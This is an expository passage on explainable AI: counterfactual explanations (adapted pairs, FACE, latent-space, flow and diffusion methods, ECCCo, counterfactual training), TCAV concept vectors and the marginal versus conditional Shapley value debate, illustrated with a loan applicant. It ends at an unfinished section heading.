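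Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, asked how often good counterfactuals exist, meaning ones that differ from the original case in at most two features. In their example, an app judges an 80 kg man to be over the alcohol limit after he drinks six units on an empty stomach in one hour. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the six units over an hour and a half. A woman of the same weight who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours is a bad one, because nobody can tell which of the four differences mattered.

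In a comparison of cases with different outcomes across 20 widely used datasets, good pairs never made up more than about 1.5% of the total, and in most datasets the figure rounded to zero. In both credit datasets, 99.9% of pairs differed in at least five features.

These percentages overstate the shortage. An applicant needs only one good counterfactual, however many bad pairs she also belongs to. Exact matching also counts incomes of $50,000 and $50,010 as different. When Keane and Smyth allowed a small tolerance on the abalone dataset, just over 20% of cases had a good counterfactual, although almost no pairs had matched exactly. But across the five datasets in their second experiment, an average of only about 11% of cases had one, even with a tolerance.

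### Adapting a known pair

For the other 89%, Keane and Smyth build a counterfactual from an existing good pair. The procedure could run as follows for the applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000.

1. Collect every pair of past cases that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features.
2. Find the pair whose refused member is most like her. Suppose he is 30, with an income of $58,000 and a balance of $5,000, and his approved counterpart differs only in having a balance of $12,000.
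3. Keep her own values for the features that the pair shares, and copy the approved member's value for the feature that differs. The candidate is aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $12,000.
4. Run the model on the candidate. If the model approves it, the search can stop. Here it refuses, because she needs $14,000.
5. Go through the real approved applicants, starting with the one nearest to her, and try each one's balance in turn. If one of them has $15,000, the model approves and that becomes the counterfactual.

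Steps 1 to 4 raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual to just over 40% on average, and step 5 raised it to almost 94%. On a wine dataset of 6,400 cases, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%.

The counterfactuals from step 4 were about 1.2 times as far from the original case as naturally occurring ones. Taking the closer of the two results whenever both steps succeeded brought the distance below that of the naturally occurring counterfactuals in all five datasets. Keane and Smyth used distance as a stand-in for usefulness and did not test the explanations on people. They based their limit of two features on psychological research into how people learn categories.

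Each value in the adapted counterfactual comes from a real case, but the combination may not. If the known pair differed in years with the current employer, step 5 could copy 20 years from a 55-year-old man to a 32-year-old woman. The procedure does not rule this out, so the 94% figure measures how often a short counterfactual exists, not how often it is plausible.

### Concepts defined by example images

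Examples can also define a concept that is neither a class nor a feature, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for measuring how much such a concept matters to an image classifier whose only inputs are pixels.

The user gathers a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. For each image, the method records the activations at one layer of the network, which are the numbers that layer computes. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images' activations.

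For an image x of class k, let a be its activations and h_k(a) the score that the rest of the network gives to the class. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h_k(a) · v

which is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a small step towards the concept. Take a layer with two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, 1), then S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and making the activations more "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), then S = −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive, so a score of 0.8 means that four in five zebra photographs respond positively. A tiny positive response counts as much as a large one.

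Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. To detect meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. For zebras, the test removed a layer in which "dotted" had scored highly. But with hundreds of runs, even a mean of 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5, so a significant result may describe a very small tendency.

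The prototype search moves the explanation towards a class prototype, whereas in TCAV the images of stripes only define the concept to test, and the network's gradients determine its score. The result can therefore contradict what the user expects. For a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV gave a relatively high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The model did often grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance.

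In a more controlled test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. Accuracy on photographs without captions gave an approximate measure of how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched this measure for both cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people also used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can be faithful, at least for concepts as distinct as these, but weaker evidence that it is easier to understand than saliency maps, because the participants never saw TCAV scores.

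### Example-defined directions in current models

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance that the choice of random examples causes in the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and mixed data. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way. If some inputs have zero sensitivity, an arbitrarily small change in the vector can change whether they count toward the score. A user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would support different conclusions. Averaging s runs divides the variance of the score by s, so several runs are still necessary however many random examples each one uses.

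Their proof holds the concept images fixed. Adding random images therefore brings the vector closer to a limit, but that limit still depends on which pictures of stripes the user collected. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work showing that two example sets for the same concept can give vectors that point in quite different directions. According to other work they cite, the direction also varies with the layer and with where the concept appears in the image.

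Researchers now use the same idea on language models, often without training a classifier. They subtract the average activations for texts that don't express a concept from the average for texts that do. The user still has to choose the layer and the position in the text at which to read the activations, and may have to try many (*From Concepts to Components*, 2025). *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts in this way, using pairs of stories that contrast each concept with its opposite.

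The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions from a model's activations without labelled examples. People then have to work out what each direction means. In *AxBench* (2025), simple methods based on labelled examples did better than sparse autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations, for instance by adding a vector to them. The two approaches can also be combined. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to remove noise from vectors derived from examples.

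So directions defined by examples have continued to work well as models have grown. Successful steering also shows that a direction affects the output, which we can't infer just because a classifier can separate two sets of examples. But steering doesn't show that the model used that direction to produce a particular answer, and *From Stories to Features* notes that a single vector may represent a concept only coarsely.

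### What real cases cost

An applicant who is shown a real case knows that somebody with exactly those values exists, which an average cannot guarantee, and she can examine every detail of the record. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2024), in *A practical exploration of the convergence of case-based reasoning*, see this completeness as an advantage over lists of feature importances, because users can compare whole situations.

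Showing a complete real case also puts privacy at risk. A bank that shows an applicant the nearest approved customer reveals that customer's age, income and balance, and in a small town the applicant may recognise him. Removing his name doesn't help much if his combination of values is rare, as it often is for criticisms. An adapted counterfactual reveals less because it copies only one or two values from other customers, and a concept vector shows none of the original examples.

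Real cases are also limited to what the records contain. If the bank has never lent to a self-employed person, it has no approved self-employed applicant to show. Records can also be out of date, and Pradeep and colleagues list having a comprehensive, up-to-date collection among the challenges of such systems. Today's model might refuse a customer whom the bank approved five years ago, and he would then not be a counterfactual for that model. The bank can check this by running the current model on his record.

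When people choose the examples that define a concept, their choices affect what it represents. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector from photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEOs wore suits. A classifier found to be sensitive to "CEO" might therefore be responding only to clothing. Repeating the test with new random images wouldn't reveal this, because the concept set would still contain the suits. Ranking unrelated images by the vector is an easy way to look for such problems.

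### Prototypes learned during training

Some networks learn prototypes during training and compute each prediction from the input's similarity to them. Removing one of these prototypes can therefore change a prediction, whereas removing a case from MMD-critic's selection changes only the summary.

A related technique, concept whitening, uses example sets much as TCAV does, but during training. Beckh and colleagues describe how it replaces certain layers of an image classifier with layers whose directions line up with chosen concepts, such as "aeroplane" and "person", using a separate set of labelled images. This gives each concept its own direction, whereas a TCAV user looks for a concept in a network that may have no clear direction for it.

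There is better reason to consider explanations from these networks faithful, because the prototypes or concepts take part in the computation. But they require a new model, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, may be expensive for anyone who already has one that works well. A new model also wouldn't help our applicant, because an explanation of the bank's new network would not explain why the old one refused her.

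## The data distribution in counterfactual explanations

Even if the model approved a real customer, our applicant may not be able to reach that customer's position from her own. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are advised to double their salary. Many people earn that much, but it is hard to reach that salary without first gaining skills. The paper's method, also called FACE, uses the data distribution to find both an approved position and a route to it from the applicant's own.

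### Routes through well-populated regions

FACE builds a graph whose points are the people in the training data, with the applicant among them.

1. Connect two people if the distance between them is at most ε and moving from one to the other breaks no stated rule, such as a ban on changing sex.
2. Give each connection a weight that combines its length with the data density at its midpoint.
3. Keep as targets the people whom the model puts in the desired class with a probability of at least t_p, and who are in places with a density of at least t_d.
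4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, to find the route from the applicant to a target with the smallest total weight.

With p̂ for the estimated density, the weight of the connection between x_i and x_j is

w_ij = −ln p̂((x_i + x_j)/2) · ‖x_i − x_j‖

Suppose a direct connection from the applicant to an approved customer has length 2 and a midpoint density of 0.05. Its weight is 2 × 2.996 = 5.99. A detour through a third person has two connections of length 1.5, each with a midpoint density of 0.5, so its total weight is 2 × 1.5 × 0.693 = 2.08. The detour is 50% longer, but FACE chooses it because the data are much denser along it.

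The sum of these weights approximates the integral of −ln p̂ along the route, and the approximation improves as the connections get shorter. A long connection can have its midpoint in a dense region even though most of its length passes through regions with little or no data, which is one reason to keep ε small.

The balance between length and density also depends on the units. Suppose the data include monthly rent, and everyone on both routes pays the same rent. Recording rent in cents instead of dollars leaves the lengths unchanged but spreads the data over a range 100 times as wide, so every density falls by a factor of 100. The direct connection then has a total weight of 15.20 and the detour 15.89, so FACE takes the direct one. Standardising the features first removes this dependence on units, though the choice of scale still affects the result. Densities above 1 give negative weights,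 which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle. Poyiadzi and colleagues assume an estimator with values between 0 and 1.

The two thresholds apply to the counterfactual point the applicant would move to. If that point is barely past the model's decision boundary and in a region with little data, she may get the loan and then default.

The original paper offers little evidence for FACE. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran it on one artificial dataset and on two MNIST images of a zero, with eight as the target class. They show the routes but report no measurements. On the artificial data, connecting each point to its 2 nearest neighbours produced no counterfactual, connecting it to 4 produced what they call a good one, and connecting it to 10, with longer connections allowed, produced a bad one. They suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, which leaves the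 user to judge when to stop.

The model is used only to determine which people qualify as targets in step 3, and the rest depends on the data. Two banks with different models can therefore give our applicant the same route, as in the prototype search without a prediction term. That route may be good advice, but it is not evidence of how either model works.

### Beyond the recorded people

FACE needs access to the whole dataset, which is a privacy risk, and it can only offer an applicant counterfactuals that are existing records in that dataset. Two later methods address these limits.

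Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, present LocalFACE, which searches a few neighbours at a time. Starting from the applicant's position, it repeatedly steps towards a nearby person with a high model score until the model's prediction changes. It then builds a small graph between the start and the end and finds the best route through it. The model's scores guide the choice of destination, so they have more influence than in FACE.

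Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. It found a route for all 2,806 test patients, in 0.45 seconds on average, and the three routes they discuss in detail used between 1.3% and 5.2% of the training data. For one feverish patient on a ventilator, the route involved lowering his temperature and taking him off the ventilator, which makes clinical sense. For another, it involved shortening the time he had already spent in intensive care, which no treatment can do, and briefly putting him back on a ventilator. They had not yet asked clinicians to assess the routes.

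Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, drop the graph. They learn a density p̂ from the data, for instance with a Bayesian network, which describes how likely each feature value is given certain others. A genetic algorithm then looks for the counterfactual and the intermediate stops that minimise the integral of −ln p̂ along the route. The stops can be anywhere in the feature space, so the applicant never sees another customer's record. Valero-Leal and colleagues report more actionable and simpler counterfactuals than existing methods on 15 synthetic datasets. But the stops no longer describe real people, and an error in the learned density can produce a stop with a combination of feature values that no person could have.

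### Why the nearest plausible counterfactual is hard to find

Searching everywhere is also mathematically harder. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what researchers have proved about how hard it is to find counterfactuals.

The clearest case is the perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If all the features are yes-or-no answers and we want to change as few as possible, we can sort the possible changes by how much each raises the total, then make them one by one, starting with the largest, until the total passes the threshold. This is fast even with thousands of features.

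Now suppose a second program must also classify the result as plausible. The largest changes may produce a combination that it rejects, and we may have to try many others. With 30 features, there are over a billion combinations. Amir and co-authors proved that the problem becomes NP-complete when the second program is an ordinary neural network. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most researchers believe that none exists.

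Even approximating the best counterfactual can be hard. Artelt and colleagues studied the standard objective, which adds the prediction error to a penalty for the changes. They proved that if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponential factor of the best. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The theorems concern counterfactuals without a plausibility check, and they assume yes-or-no features, so they don't cover features such as income or balance. They also describe worst cases, and typical cases may be much easier.

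FACE avoids the difficulty by considering only the people in the data as candidates. For N people, its running time is at most proportional to N³. But it misses any closer counterfactual that matches nobody in the data. The methods below search more widely but return a plausible counterfactual that may not be the nearest. An applicant who receives a target of $14,000 therefore can't conclude that $13,000 would have failed. Artelt and colleagues think it may be reasonable to ask for a counterfactual with useful properties instead of the best one.

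### Reconstruction error and latent-space search

Density is difficult to estimate for data with many features, such as images. Dhurandhar and co-authors (2018) instead used an autoencoder and added its squared reconstruction error, ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂², to the loss for each candidate x′. This requires training one autoencoder and running it at every step of the search.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a point with low error even where the data density is low. Suppose income and balance, in suitable units, are always equal and run from 0 to 4. An autoencoder that keeps one number can store a person's position on this diagonal. It reconstructs the point (3, 1) as (2, 2), with a squared error of 2, so the penalty discourages that point, as it should. But it reconstructs (40, 40) perfectly, although nobody is near that point. More complicated autoencoders can fail in the same way, as with the almost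 black image that Hvilshøj and colleagues found easy to reconstruct. The penalty also ignores which class an example resembles, which is why Van Looveren and Klaise added prototypes.

Another approach is to search only among the outputs of a generative model. REVISE, by Joshi and co-authors, trains a variational autoencoder, whose decoder can turn points in the latent space into new examples. The method encodes the applicant and moves her code until the model approves the decoded version. The search minimises

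yloss(M(f(z)), y⁺) + λ · cost(f(z))

where z is the code, f the decoder, M the model being explained and y⁺ the desired class. The first term, yloss, measures how far the model's prediction is from y⁺, and the cost is usually the distance from the original input.

The decoder then produces every candidate. The candidates are plausible if the decoder has learned the data well, but nothing guarantees that it has. The main drawback is having to train the generative model, and some designs require much more training than others. C3LT, which combines an autoencoder with a second generator, needs a separate set of networks for each pair of classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would need 499,500 sets.

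Restricting the search to the decoder's outputs can also change features that the model ignores. Suppose the applicant in the invented example is at (3, 1), and the model approves anyone with a balance of at least 2.5, whatever their income. The nearest counterfactual is (3, 2.5), which changes only the balance. The decoder can't produce that point because it is off the diagonal. The nearest approved point it can produce is (2.5, 2.5), which fits the data but also lowers her income. The applicant therefore learns that she should save more and earn less, even though her income doesn't affect the decision.

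### Normalising flows

A normalising flow avoids the loss of information in an autoencoder. It is a generative model made of invertible steps, so each input has exactly one code and the flow reconstructs it exactly. It also gives a density for every input:

p_X(x) = p_Z(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

Here p_Z is a simple density, usually the normal distribution, and the second factor corrects for stretching by the flow. For example, if a flow with one feature doubles each code to produce the input, the input 2 has the code 1. The standard normal density at 1 is 0.242. The flow spreads the probability over twice the width, so the density at the input 2 is half as large, 0.121.

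Dombrowski and co-authors search for counterfactuals in the space of these codes. Every input has a code, even an applicant with an income of $300,000 and a balance of $4,000, so the space itself does not exclude any inputs. To exclude such cases, a method also needs a density threshold. This threshold applies to the density that the flow has learned, which may differ from the true density.

Flows are also hard to build because each step must be invertible and the latent code must have as many dimensions as the input. Valero-Leal and colleagues tried both flows and Bayesian networks. To train the flows, they started from small weights, added noise to the training data and restored earlier versions of the network when training went wrong.

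### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many steps. To make a counterfactual, DiME adds noise to the original image and then removes it, while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target class. At each step, DiME runs another series of denoising steps, so its running time grows with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME replaces the inner series with a single estimate and is about 20 times faster. A related method, DVCE, also uses the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, so its counterfactuals depend partly on a model other than the one being explained.

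*CounterFlow* uses flow matching, which replaces the noise with a direct path from one image to another. For a matched pair of images x₀ and x₁ from different classes, training picks a time t between 0 and 1 and forms the blend (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. A network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the blend, the time and the two classes. A second loss rewards movements that the classifier assigns to the target class. To explain a new image, the method follows the predicted direction in 40 small steps.

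On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, all of its counterfactuals reached the target class, compared with 99% for C3LT and only 16% for FastDiME, which used about 900 times the computation per image. FastDiME was the only diffusion method in the comparison, so other diffusion methods might do better or worse. The tests covered only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and training on CIFAR-10 took 400,000 steps.

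Further experiments with *CounterFlow* show how much the counterfactuals depend on the data. Without the classifier loss, 68.9% of them still reached the target class. The classifier had labelled the training pairs, so it still had some influence, much as it does over class prototypes. In the full method, the prediction usually changed early on the path, and most of the later changes to the image made it more convincing. A user who compares only the first and last images can't tell which differences changed the prediction.

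The researchers also explained a deliberately impaired classifier. They left out the input scaling of the same network, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. All the counterfactuals still reached the target class, and the scores for realism and for closeness to the original class changed by at most two points. The paper presents this as a strength, since the method doesn't need an accurate classifier. But if the counterfactuals look equally good for an impaired classifier, their quality can't be used to detect the impairment. With a classifier trained to resist attacks, fewer counterfactuals reached the target class, and they looked more realistic.

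### Convincing examples that reveal little about the classifier

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object to separate models of the data mainly because, once such a model determines what a counterfactual looks like, the result no longer depends only on the classifier.

They illustrate it with an image of a nine that three methods altered so that the classifier would label it a seven. A plain distance search left the image almost unchanged, the method of Schut and colleagues produced something like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a convincing seven. The classifier gave all three a high probability of being sevens, so we can't determine which image best represents what it has learned about sevens just by checking that the prediction has changed.

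Latent-space search also hides a difference between models in the diagonal example. Suppose a second model approves anyone whose income and balance add up to at least 5. The plain search returns (3, 2.5) for the first model and (3.5, 1.5) for the second, but latent-space search returns (2.5, 2.5) for both.

To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples from the classifier itself. The energy E(x | y⁺) is minus the raw score that the classifier gives to the target class before converting its scores to probabilities. Starting from a random point, they repeat

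x ← x − (ε²/2) · ∇E(x | y⁺) + ε · r

where ε is a step size and r is random noise. The result is a set of samples to which the classifier gives high target scores. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real members of the target class.

ECCCo needs no separate model of the data. It adds two terms to the usual loss function for counterfactuals. One is the energy, and the other penalises uncertain predictions, which it detects by using held-out data to list the classes that could reasonably apply to an input. The counterfactual is therefore plausible only if the classifier has learned what real examples look like.

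The table gives results on California housing data for a set of conventional neural networks and a set of joint energy models, which are also trained to generate realistic inputs.

| Classifier | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Plain search | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Conventional | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Conventional | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Joint energy | Plain search | 0.99 | 1.71 |
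| Joint energy | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from a comparison of a conventional classifier with one that had learned to generate realistic inputs. REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for both. With ECCCo, implausibility was almost three times as high for the conventional classifier, so a developer could see from the examples that something was wrong.

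The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker. For the conventional classifier, its unfaithfulness was only 7% lower than REVISE's, while its implausibility was more than three times as high. For the joint energy models, the two methods were equally faithful. The comparison also favours ECCCo by design, because the method minimises the energy that determines the samples.

A more basic difficulty is that the measure captures something about what the network has learned, but not only what affects its decisions. One classifier might give an input raw scores of 3 for "approved" and 1 for "refused", while another gives it 13 and 11. Both predict approval with a probability of 88%, because only the difference between the scores matters, but the energies are −3 and −13. If the amount added to both scores varies from input to input, two classifiers can make identical predictions everywhere and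 still generate different samples. Different counterfactuals then count as faithful for models that would treat every applicant in the same way.

Generating the samples for this measure also requires the classifier's gradients, which decision trees don't have. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore did not apply ECCCo to decision trees, although its penalties could guide a gradient-free search. ECCCo's counterfactuals tend to be further from the original input than those of a plain search. An implausible but faithful example would be poor advice for our applicant, but more useful to the bank's developers or a regulator, who need to know whether the model would approve strange applications.

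### Changing the classifier instead

If a faithful counterfactual is only as plausible as the classifier allows, one solution is to improve the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning and use them to correct it. To the usual loss they add, among other terms,

E(x⁺ | y⁺) − E(x′ | y⁺)

where x⁺ is a real member of the target class and x′ is a counterfactual for that class. Minimising the difference raises the classifier's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects increasingly cancel out. The method also takes counterfactuals from early in the search, when the input has barely changed, and trains the classifier to keep its original prediction for them. This makes the classifier harder to fool.

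The researchers compared the resulting classifiers with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets, using a version of ECCCo to produce the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals' average distance from real members of the target class fell by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and hardly changed on the fourth, which contains census data. A second measure, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the whole set of counterfactuals with the real examples, fell by 25% to 63% on the same four datasets. On MNIST, the distance fell by 6%, and the second measure was too noisy to interpret.

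These figures include only counterfactuals that reached the target class, and on some datasets fewer did. The share fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on data about credit card defaults. The remaining cases may be the easier ones, which would exaggerate the gain in plausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the missing counterfactuals matter little, since the training removes unrealistic solutions that need only small changes, and a longer search can find others. This argument does not help an applicant who receives no counterfactual.

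Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same, except on one credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Training takes longer, but using the method for only the second half of training also brought improvements.

The results with REVISE support the objection to separate models of the data. When the researchers used it to produce the counterfactuals for training, plausibility usually improved less, and implausibility was more likely to rise. They had expected this, because a counterfactual that depends largely on the autoencoder can't provide much information about the classifier's mistakes.

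Counterfactual training resolves the objection for models that a bank has yet to train. It uses knowledge of the data to shape the model's decisions as well as the explanations, so a plausible counterfactual can also be faithful to the model. Like learning prototypes during training, it can't help an applicant who was refused under an existing model.

### Common routes and open routes

All of these methods treat common examples as better than rare ones, but the data come from past loan applicants. A route may be rare because it is difficult, or because the bank used to turn away the people who would have taken it. If the bank began lending to self-employed people last year, its records will include few of them, and FACE will penalize any route through self-employment with a high weight, even if that route is now easy.

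Small and colleagues point out that a small ε leaves people in sparse regions unconnected to the graph, which excludes underrepresented groups. LocalFACE allows longer connections if the space between two people is dense enough. This helps someone just outside a dense region more than someone with few similar people in any direction.

Even a group that stays connected can get worse advice. Suppose two groups of applicants reach approval by different routes, each of length 3 and with a density of 0.5 within its own group. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the records and don't overlap, the densities in the combined data are 0.45 and 0.05. FACE then gives the majority's route a weighted length of 2.40 and the minority's 8.99. It would send a member of the minority along the majority's route even if that route were over three times as long for her as the minority's. Estimating the density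 separately for each group would correct this, but only with enough data on the smaller group and a good reason to divide people that way.

Conversely, a particular person may be unable to follow a common route. Many customers may have raised their incomes by working longer hours, which our applicant can't do if she cares for a relative. The graph also doesn't show that anyone made the change, because it connects different people at one moment instead of following the same person over time. Many customers may have balances of $4,000, $9,000 and $14,000 without any of them having moved from one amount to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues left the comparison with real changes over time to future work.

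FACE lets a user remove connections that are closed to her, such as any that require a divorce or a new job. It does not let her add a route that is missing from the records, so it cannot recommend a newly opened route until enough other people have taken it.

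## The data distribution in feature attributions

Unlike a counterfactual method, a feature attribution method can't ignore the data distribution and still return an answer. To measure what a feature contributed, it has to compare the prediction with the model's prediction without that feature, but a model trained on age, income and balance can't make a prediction from age and income alone. The method therefore fills in a value for balance, usually many values in turn, and averages the predictions. The choice of these values is prior knowledge about the data, and it can change the attribution even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

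### Two ways to remove a feature

Most of the debate about this choice concerns Shapley values, the numbers that SHAP computes. Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the method keeps the applicant's own values for the features in the set S and fills in the rest. With M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

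φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when j joins the features in S. The first is a weight, which makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could join. The values add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one, as in the loan example.

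The formula does not specify how to fill in the removed features, R. There are two main options:

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], which draws the removed features from the whole dataset and ignores the kept ones
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ], which draws them only from cases that match the kept ones

To remove our applicant's balance, the marginal version replaces it with balances drawn from all applicants, while the conditional version draws only from 32-year-old applicants who earn $50,000. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

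### A model with one feature it never uses

Suppose x1 records whether an applicant owns her home and x2 whether she has home insurance. Half of all applicants own their home, half have home insurance, and the two features have the same value for 90% of applicants. The model is f = x1, so it approves homeowners and does not use insurance. Consider an applicant who has both, so the input is (1, 1).

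| Features kept | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the row where we know just that she is insured. The marginal version still draws home ownership from everybody and gets 0.5, while the conditional version draws it from insured people, 90% of whom own their homes.

With two features, both weights in the formula are ½. The marginal attributions are

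φ1 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ2 = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional ones are

φ1 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3

φ2 = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

Insurance receives 40% of the credit in the conditional version, although the model never uses that feature. If the features always agreed, each would receive 0.25.

This is consistent with the rule, one of those that define Shapley values, that a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to v, because knowing about the insurance raises v from 0.5 to 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter rule, which gives zero to any feature that cannot change f, and only the marginal version satisfies it.

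### The case for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an attribution should measure what each input does to the model's output. They separate the applicant's true characteristics from the values that someone types into the model. Typing "uninsured" changes one input and leaves the others alone, whatever the link between insurance and ownership in the world. The average prediction after such an intervention is exactly the marginal v(S), so we can calculate it without knowing what causes what outside the computer. (Asymmetric and causal Shapley values, discussed in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), do use such causal knowledge.)

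Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations and used marginal expectations as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal expectations are the correct choice for the definition too, and they wanted to stop others from "improving" the approximation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had proposed such an improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, in 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone sensor data, and found that the conditional version had larger errors.

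The two papers disagree because they measure error against different targets. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the true ones. Janzing and colleagues take a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. We can't determine which target to prefer from either comparison.

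### The case for the conditional version

The marginal version can evaluate the model on inputs that never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. Replacing the removed pixels with pixels from other digits produces a jumble of strokes, which the network was not trained to classify. Such jumbles lie outside the data manifold, the region that realistic inputs occupy.

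A variant of the insurance example shows how large the effect can be. Let the two features always agree, and let the model be f = 11·x1 − 10·x2. Every real applicant gets the same score as under f = x1, and the conditional attributions are still 0.25 each. But the marginal attributions are now 5.5 for ownership and −5 for insurance, for a gap of only 0.5. They correctly describe the formula, since an uninsured homeowner would score 11. A developer would want to know that, but the attributions would puzzle an applicant, because there are no uninsured homeowners.

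Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 synthetic cases had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give its five largest attributions to those five features. With the marginal version, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. This version fills in features from other cases, which mixes zeros with ones and so creates more outliers. The conditional version failed far less often.

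This is good evidence against the marginal version for data with strong dependencies. But it makes the conditional version look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers knew the true distribution and could sample from it directly.

Their other main experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The two networks' predictions matched on 98.5% of the data, but the overall marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions remained similar.

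Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal attributions can hide a model's dependence on sex. A regulator who relied on the zero would miss that almost every decision had stayed the same. But the zero is also correct, in that entering a different sex no longer changes the output. Conditional attributions give sex credit whenever it correlates with something the model uses, as they did with insurance above. A regulator therefore can't use them to distinguish a bank that concealed discrimination from one whose model uses a feature that happens to differ between men and women.

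Conditional attributions are identical for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. This is a milder form of the problem with FACE, which can give the same route for models that disagree about many applicants. The same property also means that a model's conditional attributions increasingly describe the data as the model becomes more accurate. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest.

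### Does the choice depend on the use?

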